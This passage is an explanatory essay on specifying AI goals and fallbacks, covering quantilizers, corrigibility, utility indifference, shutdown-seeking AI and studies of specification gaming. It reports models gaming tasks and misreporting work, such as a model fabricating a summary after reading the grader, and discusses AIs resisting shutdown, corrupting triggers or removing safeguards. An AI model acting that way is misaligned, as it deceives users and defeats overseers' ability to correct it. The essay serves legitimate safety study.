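As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. If one human plan in a million would cause a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. A maximiser would be certain to cause one if the catastrophic plan scored highest. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on average harm achieves a higher expected utility.

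MIRI notes that the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of γ and that quantilizers do poorly when they make repeated decisions. A system that takes the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times more likely, because each step can multiply its probability by 10. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects.

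Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explored that last weakness. The guarantee is useful only if the *good* an action can do beyond what the written goal counts is limited. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so following γ looks safe, but the top 1% of actions by the written goal might all come from the harmful half.

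Carey also compared quantilizers with a maximiser and with plain imitation in three computer games, each with a misleading reward. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser by the true measure in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, when they copied the top 1% of the human demonstrations, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results are better evidence that quantilizers protect against extreme solutions than that they can greatly outperform people.

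The guarantee that limits the chance of disaster also limits the chance that the fallback instruction succeeds. Suppose one human plan in a trillion would make the programmer Lord of the Universe in the sense she intends. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of picking such a plan. To get even a 50% chance, she would have to set q at 2 in a trillion or lower, and the limit on expected cost would then be at least 500 billion times that of ordinary behaviour. With a sensible q, the system would instead do something like help her run for office.

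### Treating the instruction as evidence

The programmer could also have the system treat her definition as a clue to what she wants, instead of taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her function doesn't penalise because she never thought of it.

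Their method assumes that Alice chose a function that works well on the maps she had in mind. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the possible true goals:

P(true goal | written goal, test maps) ∝ P(written goal | true goal, test maps) × P(true goal)

The first factor on the right is larger when the behaviour produced by the written goal scores better under the true goal on those maps. Her maps had no lava, so she could have written the same goal whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but becomes fairly confident about grass.

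The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that lava is harmless and a 20% chance that crossing it loses 10 points, while a detour loses 3. Crossing loses 2 points on average, so a robot that plans by the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot judge each path by the worst of several plausible goals. By that measure, crossing loses 10 points and the detour loses 3, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible goals.

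In the experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often a robot entered a lava square. When the robot had a separate sensor signal for each kind of terrain, the method reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often drove in. The method also helped when lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another. In a harder version, the robot had no signal for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square, but still mostly avoided it. The robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

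In the situations the programmer had in mind, a lord had the title, obedience, control and a pleasant life all at once, so we can't tell from her phrase which of them she cares about. A cautious system applying the method to the fallback would look for a future that scores well on every reading, which rules out both the bare certificate and the coma.

But it can consider only the goals on its list of possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless that list includes a reasonable approximation of the true goal, so somebody still has to supply candidates that cover most of what the programmer values. They also found that caution keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as from lava. A universe ruled by the programmer would be unfamiliar in almost every respect. If the system compares each plan with leaving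 things as they are, which is one of the options they tested, it will tend to do nothing whenever the plausible goals disagree strongly. That would prevent the paperclips, but it wouldn't make the programmer Lord of the Universe.

They expect that systems will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The system might describe a few possible reigns and ask the programmer which one she meant. She may not know, since she wrote the line to prevent a disaster and probably gave little thought to what she would do as Lord.

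## Does an AI that understands English remove the difficulty?

If the programmer types her sentence about paperclips into a language model, it can explain what she is afraid of, guess that "Lord of the Universe" is partly a joke, and ask which kind of lordship she has in mind, without her first defining a paperclip. Well before such models existed, people were arguing about whether this kind of understanding would make an AI safe. They disagreed mainly about when a machine would come to understand its instructions and what would make it act on that understanding.

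### Would a clever machine notice the mistake?

Stories about literal-minded AIs seem to need a machine that is both brilliant and obtuse, and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore criticises them for this in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. One of his targets is a 2012 example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore thinks it is inconsistent to describe this machine as too intelligent for anyone to stop and also as believing that kindness to people might mean forcing them into something they violently object to. If a person suggested the drip, most others would take it as a sign of insanity.

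Loosemore also proposes a safeguard he calls "checking code", a separate part of the program that would step in at any hint of a mismatch between the AI's plan and what its programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but had added that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore answers that rewiring a brain is an action, so the AI would have to run the check first. He argues that it would skip the check only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, which they don't have to do.

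Designers can choose the order. But somebody still has to write the check, which requires distinguishing between asking people and influencing them. An AI can't ask its programmers a question without affecting their answers. If it describes the drip as "lasting relief from suffering" and leaves out the needle, they may well agree. A rule against misleading descriptions would prevent this, but "misleading" is no easier to define in code than "Lord".

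Loosemore objects more broadly to the type of machine these stories assume, which he calls a "Canonical Logical AI". It stores explicit statements with transparent meanings and has a utility function that scores every state of the world, so one badly written goal can ruin everything. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Motivation in such a system would be spread throughout it and would depend heavily on context. He says nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of the logical type, whereas he thinks human minds already work by swarm relaxation.

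Loosemore adds that an AI as intelligent as its makers would know how fallible it was, including that many of its concepts were vague, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had cut some searches short for lack of time. He calls the opposite assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Without that doctrine, a machine faced with a crowd of protesting engineers could consider that its own reasoning was wrong. He expects it would then find the incoherence in its design and modify itself to be more stable and probably safer.

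### Correcting a belief and correcting a goal

Whether self-doubt helps depends on what the machine doubts. The paperclip maximizer in the first section could run its old factory for 1 million clips, or clear a village for an expected 1.8 million. Suppose its world model also contains an excellent account of the programmer's wishes. It is 99.9% sure that she would object to clearing the village, and gives only a 1% chance that she would object to the factory. If its utility is the number of clips, the two sums are the same as before:

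EU(village) = 1,800,000

EU(factory) = 1,000,000

Her objection doesn't appear in either of them. The machine can doubt its steel forecasts or its arithmetic, but every error it corrects makes it better at producing clips. Now suppose the utility function counts clips only if she does not object to how the machine made them:

EU(village) = 0.001 × 1,800,000 = 1,800

EU(factory) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

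With the same knowledge, the machine now leaves the village alone. A self-doubting AI of the kind Loosemore describes would behave well with this second function. But intelligence doesn't turn the first function into the second. If the machine considers making the switch itself, it has to judge the switch by its current function, and by that standard running the factory and sparing the village means making 800,000 fewer clips.

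Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave this kind of reply to Loosemore in 2013, under the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Matthew Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the slogan is easy to misread. Bensinger was describing an AI that pursues the goal in its code too exactly and gives no weight to what the programmer intended by it, not an AI that disobeys.

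Timing is central to Bensinger's case. Programmers write the goal for a "seed", an early system that will later improve itself into a powerful one. The seed understands very little, and the programmers don't fully understand their own values. By the time the system is clever enough to know what they meant, the original goal already controls it. They might add an instruction to drop the original values and become friendly once the system is clever enough to know what friendliness is. But they have to code that instruction too, and nothing in the seed defines "friendliness". They would have to give it criteria for recognising friendliness, and if those were slightly wrong, the system would turn itself into something other than friendly.

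A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes makes the same point with an analogy. People can understand the process that produced their desires without adopting its aim. They have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they did not conclude that contraceptives were abhorrent.

This answers the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to correct its own goal. Loosemore could still say that a sensible designer would build in the second utility function from the start. Bensinger's answer depends on the goal coming first and the understanding later.

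### When the understanding comes first

Bostrom assumed the same order in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI with the final goal of making people happy might realise its programmers had meant something else by that, but would still pursue the goal they had coded. The obvious objection today is that language models grasp what people mean by such goals long before they become superintelligent.

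Bostrom's passage is still true of a machine built the way he describes, but the objection removes much of the reason to build one that way. If a modest system that people can still control already understands "make people happy without tricking them", its makers can use that understanding when they set the goal of a more powerful system. Bostrom's own list of designs includes "motivational scaffolding", in which programmers install the real goal after the machine has acquired good concepts. Developers now work in a similar way, first training a model on a vast amount of writing and then shaping its behaviour.

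People at MIRI had expected something different. Barnett quotes a 2010 exchange in which someone remarked that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If that had been right, no machine would have understood English early enough to help. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. He said this had changed some of their views about AI.

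Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing an AI's understanding of human values from a transparent function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI could understand human values perfectly but lie about them or say nothing. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those outcomes.

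Barnett complains that MIRI's writers had presented the function as a hard problem in its own right. Soares wrote in a paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron.

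In his 2024 note on the Outcome Pump essay, Yudkowsky said that his point concerns what an AI has to *value*, and that he never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. Barnett replied that he had never accused him of thinking so. He argued that a good function for rating outcomes simplifies the job of instilling values, because the programmer only has to get the machine to care about what that function rates highly, which is much simpler than conveying all of human morality to it.

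Yudkowsky rejected this, saying that nobody has a way to direct an AI at a chosen goal and that a function also has to exist somewhere as a physical object. If the function is a person who presses a button when she approves, an AI that experiments will find that it can get the same signal by drugging her or building a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more hopeful that people would keep control of the supervision, partly because judging work tends to be easier than producing it, and partly because they can use other software to help them judge.

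The difficulty may depend less on the complexity of human values than on whether programmers can steer a system toward a chosen goal. Suppose they had no influence on which goal it ended up with, and every goal of a given length was equally likely. A goal that takes 100 bits to write down would then be one of 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30. Human values surely need far more than 100 bits, but the programmers would have no real chance of getting the 100-bit goal either, so they need some way of steering in both cases. If they find a method for tying a system's choices to a concept it has already learned, the length of that concept may hardly matter.

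Yudkowsky is right about how much information human values contain, but this was a much greater obstacle when somebody would have had to write it all down. Barnett has shown that the obstacle has shrunk. A reviewer of his post thought most people in the discussion had changed their minds in the same way. In 2007 they had believed that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that by then it would be too late. The extracted version may still not be good enough, because a judge as reliable as an average person will make errors that a strong optimiser can find.

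A year later, Barnett restated his view in a more testable form. He wrote that language models understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended. This claim about behaviour depends on how developers get a text to affect what a model does.

### How a sentence becomes behaviour

The quickest way to give the model the instruction is through the system prompt, a text that the developer places in front of every conversation. The model processes this text together with the rest of its input to produce a reply. Nothing in the software marks one sentence as the goal. The line about paperclips affects the reply through the same calculations as the customer's question about delivery times, and earlier training determines how much weight it gets. The model also receives its evidence as text. If someone writes in a message that the AI is about to turn everything into paperclips,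 the model has to work out whether this is a report, a joke or an attempt to gain power by triggering the fallback.

Training is a more lasting method. Developers write long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A developer can include such a document in the training text or write example conversations that follow it. The developer can also give it to a grader, often a second language model, which scores each reply against the relevant rule. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores.

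To train a model to follow the fallback instruction this way, the programmer would write the instruction as a sentence and then have people or models write practice scenarios, such as one in which an AI that runs a stationery firm orders a suspicious quantity of steel. The model responds to each scenario, the grader compares the response with the sentence, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers. Years later, the model might face a real situation of the kind the scenarios imitate.

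Her meaning can get lost at each of these steps. The sentence may be ambiguous. The scenarios may share some accidental feature, like the coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The grader's score depends on its reading of the sentence, and is usually based only on what the model wrote and did in a simulation. The adjustment can produce any internal rule that earns the same scores. Finally, the model has to recognise the real case when it arrives. Understanding English well helps most with the first step and with the grader's reading of the sentence, but it does little to determine which internal rule the training produces.

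Her sentence may also conflict with the rest of the document. If the document tells the model never to help anyone seize absolute power, a model that understands her sentence perfectly will still refuse to carry it out.

The benchmark *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests models that judge whether a reply has followed its instructions. Some of the instructions are conditional, so the reply has to choose the right branch. In one example, a model reading customer comments should identify the products in a positive comment and analyse the reasons behind a negative one. In one test, the judge picks the best of eight replies, and the researchers check how good its choice was.

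A judge that seldom makes mistakes can still teach a model a lot of wrong behaviour when correct replies are rare. Suppose a judge accepts every correct reply, but also accepts 5% of the faulty ones. For each batch of eight replies, the averages would be:

| Share of replies that are correct | Correct replies accepted | Faulty replies accepted | Faulty share of all accepted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
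| 50% | 4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.36 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 83% |

If the model rarely handles a staged catastrophe correctly at first, most of the rewarded behaviour will be behaviour that fooled the judge.

Developers can avoid this kind of error by using rules that an ordinary program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. But *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained on such rules may learn to satisfy them at the expense of the main task. A model asked for a report that uses the word "budget" five times can score full marks with five pointless sentences about budgets. The researchers instead give the model an outline to turn into a document, attach each constraint to particular sections, and also assess the document itself. They found that training on these tasks was much less prone to this problem than training on a common set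 of simple constraints, though the strongest models still struggled with the harder tasks.

### Following an if-then instruction

The fallback line has the form "if this holds, do A; otherwise do B", and companies already use many such instructions. *Test, then Route* (2026) lists some typical ones, which tell a model to refuse requests for medical advice and answer others, to send messages about refunds to the billing department and the rest to support, or to flag an order if its total exceeds a limit.

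The researchers examined a model's internal state while it followed rules like the last one. They ran the model on two inputs, copied its internal state at a certain depth from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In one test, Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, followed the rule correctly 96.4% of the time. Copying in the layer 20 state from a run in which the condition had come out the other way flipped the answer in 99% of cases. A copy designed to test whether that layer already held the finished answer changed it in only 2%. The model seems to determine first whether the condition holds, then turn the result into an answer a few layers later.

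This bears on the link, the first section's term for whatever makes a system act on the line. In this small model, the result of the test controls the action, although nobody wrote a switch. An error rate of 3.6% would be far too high for the fallback, but larger models can presumably do better on such a simple rule. The condition is harder to handle. An order total or a request for medical advice appears in the prompt, but whether the model is about to turn everything into paperclips depends on what it would do over months or years, and the prompt doesn't contain that information.

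Models do much worse when an instruction is one of many. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real applications in which models use tools and carry out tasks over several steps. The instructions averaged 1,717 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 11.9 constraints. The best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions. Conditional constraints were among those that caused new difficulties, and models did worse on longer instructions.

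A model that fails most of these instructions may still obey about 90% of the individual constraints. If it obeys each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, it obeys all 11.9 with probability p^11.9, which equals 0.30 when p is about 0.90. These were the models of early 2025, and later ones may score higher. For the programmer, 90% is the relevant figure, because her fallback would be one line in a long document and the model might drop that line.

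A newer benchmark suggests the difficulty remains. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads its constraints over several turns of a conversation and includes only tasks in which a strong model has satisfied every constraint, so none is impossible. With three constraints, most of the 14 models tested kept only about a third of the pass rate they had with one, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. For a model that starts at 41%, each added constraint multiplies the pass rate by roughly 0.58, lowering it to about 24% with two constraints and about 14% with three.

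These results provide little evidence about whether a model misreads its instructions as the enchanted broom does. Most of the failures are probably lapses, as when a person who understands a recipe forgets the salt. But a forgotten fallback is still useless, and nobody would find out until it was needed.

### Seeing the flaw and using it

Specification gaming, a different kind of failure, fits the slogan about the genie better. It occurs when a system does something its developers or users did not intend but which scores highly on the measure they use. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which language models can do this.

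In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete tasks stored in separate text files, but one file is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check loosely whether every task has an answer in the right format. A model games the task if it submits an invented answer without mentioning that the file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

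Other settings are subtler. In one, the model handles customer complaints and should send each customer a link for rating its performance. Its score for gaming is how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. If it leaves the link out for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, the score is 20 percentage points. In another, the model sorts a user's emails into those worth reading and those to ignore, and one email recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. In a third, the model gets a programming problem with a faulty test that only a wrong program can pass.

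Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates, and the two Claude models had the lowest. These models are all older now, so the figures don't show how the newest ones behave.

The experiments also bear on Loosemore's prediction that a more thoughtful machine would notice that it was going wrong. They suggest that extra reasoning is at best an unreliable way to prevent gaming. When the amount of reasoning before acting was varied, all the models gamed the tasks more often at the high setting than at the low one, though the difference was within the margin of error in three of six cases. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming, and the two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

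Training had a larger effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, such as mathematics and programming. The second model gamed the tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in settings that didn't involve programming and by 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in those that did. Many of the training problems involved programming, so the models may have learned the habit there, although the researchers say it could also have come from harmless training.

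In some settings, it isn't clear whether the models knew that nobody wanted this. In one, the model is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and a reasonable person might conclude that the points are what matters. The case with the empty file is much clearer, because a person who wants a summary of an article has no use for a summary of an empty file. Even there, the model may not have represented the user's wishes at all while it worked on the task, so "knows but doesn't care" could overstate how much it knew.

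Language models are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine, since whatever motivates them is spread over billions of numbers and responds to context. He was right that such systems would mostly avoid absurdly literal readings of instructions. But this structure doesn't determine what a system favours, and training can adjust all those numbers to produce whatever behaviour scores highly.

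The programmer could add another sentence to address this. The researchers tried telling models explicitly not to exploit certain features of their environment, and giving them a way to bail out of a task they couldn't complete. Both substantially reduced the gaming. This gives Barnett fair support, because plain English changed the models' behavior. But some gaming remained, which is less encouraging for a fallback that has to work the first time.

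### What a model learns from the wording of its training

Instructions given during training can have a counterintuitive effect on a model. A model that finds a flaw in its training tasks and is rewarded for exploiting it may start to misbehave in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite studies, including 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned certain exploits went on to worse behaviour, including sabotaging code and human oversight. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

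One countermeasure, "inoculation prompting", is to tell the model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, when the instruction is gone. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions learns to be a system that cheats, while a model rewarded for cheating on request only learns to do as it is told. The tasks, the cheating and the rewards can be identical in both cases, but one added sentence changes what the model learns. This is good evidence that a model's understanding of English affects how training shapes it, which neither Loosemore nor Bensinger could have observed.

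The improvement may be less complete than it appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might pass every ordinary test but return to the bad behaviour when its input resembles the setting where it learned that behaviour. Training has then given the model a conditional rule that nobody wrote and whose trigger is unknown.

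The same could happen to the programmer's own rule if she trains it on staged catastrophes. A real plan to convert the planet would probably reach the model as purchase orders, delivery schedules and maintenance reports, and perhaps a few of them would contain the word "paperclip".

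## Can a fallback be simpler than the goal it replaces?

Much of the programmer's trouble comes from the outcome she chose. If she gives up on becoming Lord of the Universe, she can write a simpler fallback, such as "make no more than 10,000 paperclips a day" or "if you are about to turn everything into paperclips, switch yourself off".

In March 2011 someone started a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* The poster noted that many people thought a few built-in rules, like the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, would make such a machine safe, and asked where to find the arguments against this. The first answer described a paperclip maximizer with a limit of 10,000 clips a day. The machine could delete the limit or build a second maximizer without one. It could also make giant clips that later break up into millions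 of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second.

### A rule around a goal and a term inside it

In this example the limit is outside the goal. The search still ranks plans by the number of clips, while separate code stops the machine from making more than 10,000 a day, or 3.65 million a year. If a second machine could make a million a day, building it would add 365 million a year, so that plan ranks far higher, and the limit doesn't prevent it.

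The programmer could instead put the limit inside the goal, by giving no credit for clips beyond the first 10,000 on any day:

U = Σ min(n_d, 10,000)

Here n_d is the number of clips that all machines together make on day d. A second machine no longer adds to the score, and neither does deleting the limit. But the machine can still exploit a careless definition. If a "day" means one turn of the planet, it can raise its score by spinning the Earth faster, because more days bring more credit.

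One contributor to the thread compared two businessmen in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings in tax. One wants only money, so he pays the tax he legally owes and moves the rest of his profits to a tax shelter. The other wants money but also likes paying tax because it helps his country, so he never looks for a shelter. Another contributor said that an optimiser searching for plans discards those that miss its target, but has no reason to discard one that gets round a constraint.

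But putting the limit inside the goal doesn't make the AI harmless. A contributor who suggested a capped reward conceded that the AI would probably still wipe out all life to protect its future production.

The switch in the first section, which replaced the clip count with U_lord, was also a rule placed around a goal. Until the switch operates, the system ranks plans by how many clips they produce, and fewer clips are produced if the switch operates. A system that can rewrite its own code would therefore remove the switch.

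### Whether a weak safeguard is worth having

Several people in the thread defended safeguards anyway. One compared them to a line at the end of a cake recipe telling the cook to keep the oven door closed and turn off the heat if the cake catches fire. The line limits the damage if the recipe is wrong, even though it doesn't explain how to bake.

Another contributor reported Yudkowsky's view that a provably perfect safeguard may be no easier to build than an AI that provably wants what its makers want. A defender called this "true, but irrelevant", since nobody has ever proved software of that complexity correct. He thought people should ask how much a safeguard changes the probability of disaster.

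The answer depends partly on how the builders react. If an AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a safeguard stops one disaster in five, the risk falls to 24%. But if the safeguard makes the builders confident enough to release a system whose chance would be 40% without it, the risk rises to 32%. One sceptic in the thread guessed that failsafes mostly create a false sense of security. Nobody there had evidence about which effect is larger, but the defenders were right that a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

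A fallback still has to last when an AI writes an improved version of itself. The AI has no reason to copy a rule that its goal doesn't mention, so the rule may disappear after a few versions.

A newcomer to the debate proposed something very close to the programmer's instruction. A hidden part of the AI, walled off from the rest, would watch for a thought such as "all humans must be destroyed" and switch the machine off if one appeared. This would work only while the AI remained ignorant of its own design, because it could plan around a mechanism it knew about. Yudkowsky had already ruled out safeguards of that kind in 2001.

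### What an if-then goal rewards

To give the AI no reason to delete the fallback, the programmer can put it inside the goal as well:

U = U_main if the trigger stays false

U = U_fallback if the trigger becomes true

The AI is now scored in both cases, so it has an incentive to bring about whichever one scores higher. If the main goal is worth 100 and the fallback 20, the AI gains up to 80 by preventing the trigger. If the fallback is worth 150 instead, the AI gains up to 50 by causing the trigger.

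Her existing functions are much further apart than this. The clip count can reach 1.8 million, while U_lord never exceeds 1, so the AI would give up almost all its clips to keep the trigger false. It might keep it false by abandoning the plan to convert the planet, or by corrupting the program that computes the trigger. If she multiplies U_lord by 10 million to compensate, the AI does best by making the trigger true, which it can do by preparing in earnest to turn everything into paperclips, the emergency she wrote the fallback for.

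In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that both incentives arise in a simple model. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. In their model, the AI takes an action, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. One utility function applies if they have pressed the button and another if they haven't.

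The programmer's trigger can take the place of the button. Say the trigger has a 50% chance of becoming true, and the AI can give up 10 units of its main goal to move that chance to 10% or 90%. The fallback's value stays the same whichever action it takes. The expected utilities are then:

| Value of the fallback | Leave the trigger alone | Pay 10 to make it less likely | Pay 10 to make it more likely |
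|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 150 | 125 | 96 | 144 |

If interfering loses the AI this much value, it leaves the trigger alone as long as the fallback is worth between 77.5 and 102.5. If interfering loses it only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 99.775 and 100.025. A more capable system will usually find ways to interfere that lose it less, so the programmer has to match the two values ever more closely and keep them matched as the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that begins indifferent to shutdown gains a reason to resist it if it wins the lottery.

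They also considered adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. A penalty leaves the original incentive in place, so the AI would look for some form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would repair by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

### Making the AI indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a correction that automatically keeps the two values equal. It describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. Normally the AI would have to seize the detonator before misbehaving. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as misbehaving without being blown up, it could skip that step, and this simpler plan would leave the explosives under human control.

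In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the fallback's score receives a correction f, which depends on the action a that the AI takes before the trigger:

U = U_main if the trigger stays false

U = U_fallback + f(a) if the trigger becomes true

f(a) = E[U_main | false, a] − E[U_fallback | true, a]

The first expectation is the main goal's expected score if the AI takes action a and the trigger stays false. The second is the fallback's expected score if the trigger becomes true. With a main goal worth 100 and a fallback worth 20, f is 100 − 20 = 80. With a fallback worth 150, f is 100 − 150 = −50. In both cases the corrected fallback is worth 100, so the AI gains nothing by changing the trigger's probability. If changing it would lower the main goal's score to 90, the correction would lower the fallback's to 90 as well, so the AI doesn't change it.

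Once the trigger is true, f is a fixed number. Adding 80 to the score of every remaining option doesn't change their order, so the AI picks the option that scores highest under the fallback.

The online reference article *Utility indifference*, on Arbital, describes the general case as a switch from one utility function to another. The AI should want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, but it should not want to prevent people from using the switch or cause them to use it. The correction removes the incentives in the table, but Soares and colleagues found that it still fails in important ways.

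The correction gives the AI no reason to keep the fallback working. For example, an AI that writes software for heavy construction machinery could make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes slightly more effort. Suppose the safe software gives the main goal a score of 100 and the fallback a score of 20. Careless software raises the main goal's score to 100.01, but the fallback's score falls to −1,000 because the machines keep running after shutdown. The correction then adds 1,100.01 to the fallback's score, which brings it up to 100.01, the same as the main goal's. The AI therefore chooses the careless software, however much damage the machines could cause.

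The same thing would happen to the programmer's line. If the AI could save a fraction of a second by deleting the file that identifies "me", it would do so, because the correction fully compensates it for a ruined fallback.

The correction also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Imagine that a coin flip decides whether the main goal ends up worth 10 or nothing. An AI that just watches expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_main | false] is 10. The correction gives the AI 10 on tails too, so it builds the arm. With the programmer's trigger, bad news such as a late delivery of steel could play the role of tails, and the AI would make her Lord of the Universe because it expected to make fewer paperclips. An AI that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something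 destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve this second problem, because the AI would then judge its actions by what they cause and would not treat the unpressed button as evidence of good luck. They found the problem with the machinery harder to fix, because the AI is supposed to maximise its main goal until the trigger, and keeping the fallback in working order always makes it achieve that goal a little less well.

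Armstrong wanted to connect the explosives to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't change. If the AI became certain that one result was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. But the programmer's trigger depends on the AI's own plans, so the AI may well become certain of the result before it happens.

### Shutdown as the goal

Switching off is the simplest outcome the programmer could choose, because it doesn't require a ruler, a title or a description of a good life. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. People would put obstacles between the AI and its off-button, and remove them once the AI had done some useful work.

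Someone worried about hacking, for instance, could lock the shutdown button in a safe that an AI can open only by cracking its codes. An AI that can't hack has to earn its shutdown by doing its job, but if it learns to hack, it can open the safe and switch itself off. Someone who wants an AI to stay off the internet could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

If gaining a dangerous ability gives an AI access to its shutdown button, the fallback needs no separate trigger function. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or get an honest forecast from the AI. The designer still has to decide where to put the button. If it is too easy to reach, the AI shuts down before doing anything useful, and if it is too hard to reach, the AI becomes dangerous before it can shut down.

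Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to train for than other goals, since the AI can be rewarded whenever it presses a shutdown button in training. But the AI might learn to care about the button itself, and then disconnect the wire so that it can keep pressing the button. They think building shutdown more deeply into the learning procedure could prevent this.

They see another advantage in shutdown, because the AI can't do anything further once it succeeds. An AI that has made 1,000 paperclips, by contrast, may go on checking its count forever, much as the earlier system kept guarding the programmer's title. An AI also can't falsely believe that it has shut down, because it has to be running to believe anything.

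In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues object that an AI with a strong enough preference for shutdown would manipulate people into pressing the button, perhaps by deliberately causing harm. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a fault in the AI's surroundings, which people could correct in the next version. If an AI that should draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to annoy its users, the users could shut it down slowly, cutting its computing power until it can barely run. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to get shut down than drawing cute animals.

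That reply is convincing for disturbing pictures but weaker for an AI that can do severe damage at its first attempt, because people would have every reason to stop it as fast as possible, and the AI could predict that. Goldstein and Robinson admit that effective surroundings may be impossible to design for a superintelligence, though they doubt that anyone could easily prove it. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then building systems with other goals. The released systems would then no longer have the fallback.

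### Shutdown first, useful work second

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) turns the idea into an explicit fallback. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to do something useful. This reverses the order in the programmer's line, where the useful task comes first and the emergency goal takes over later.

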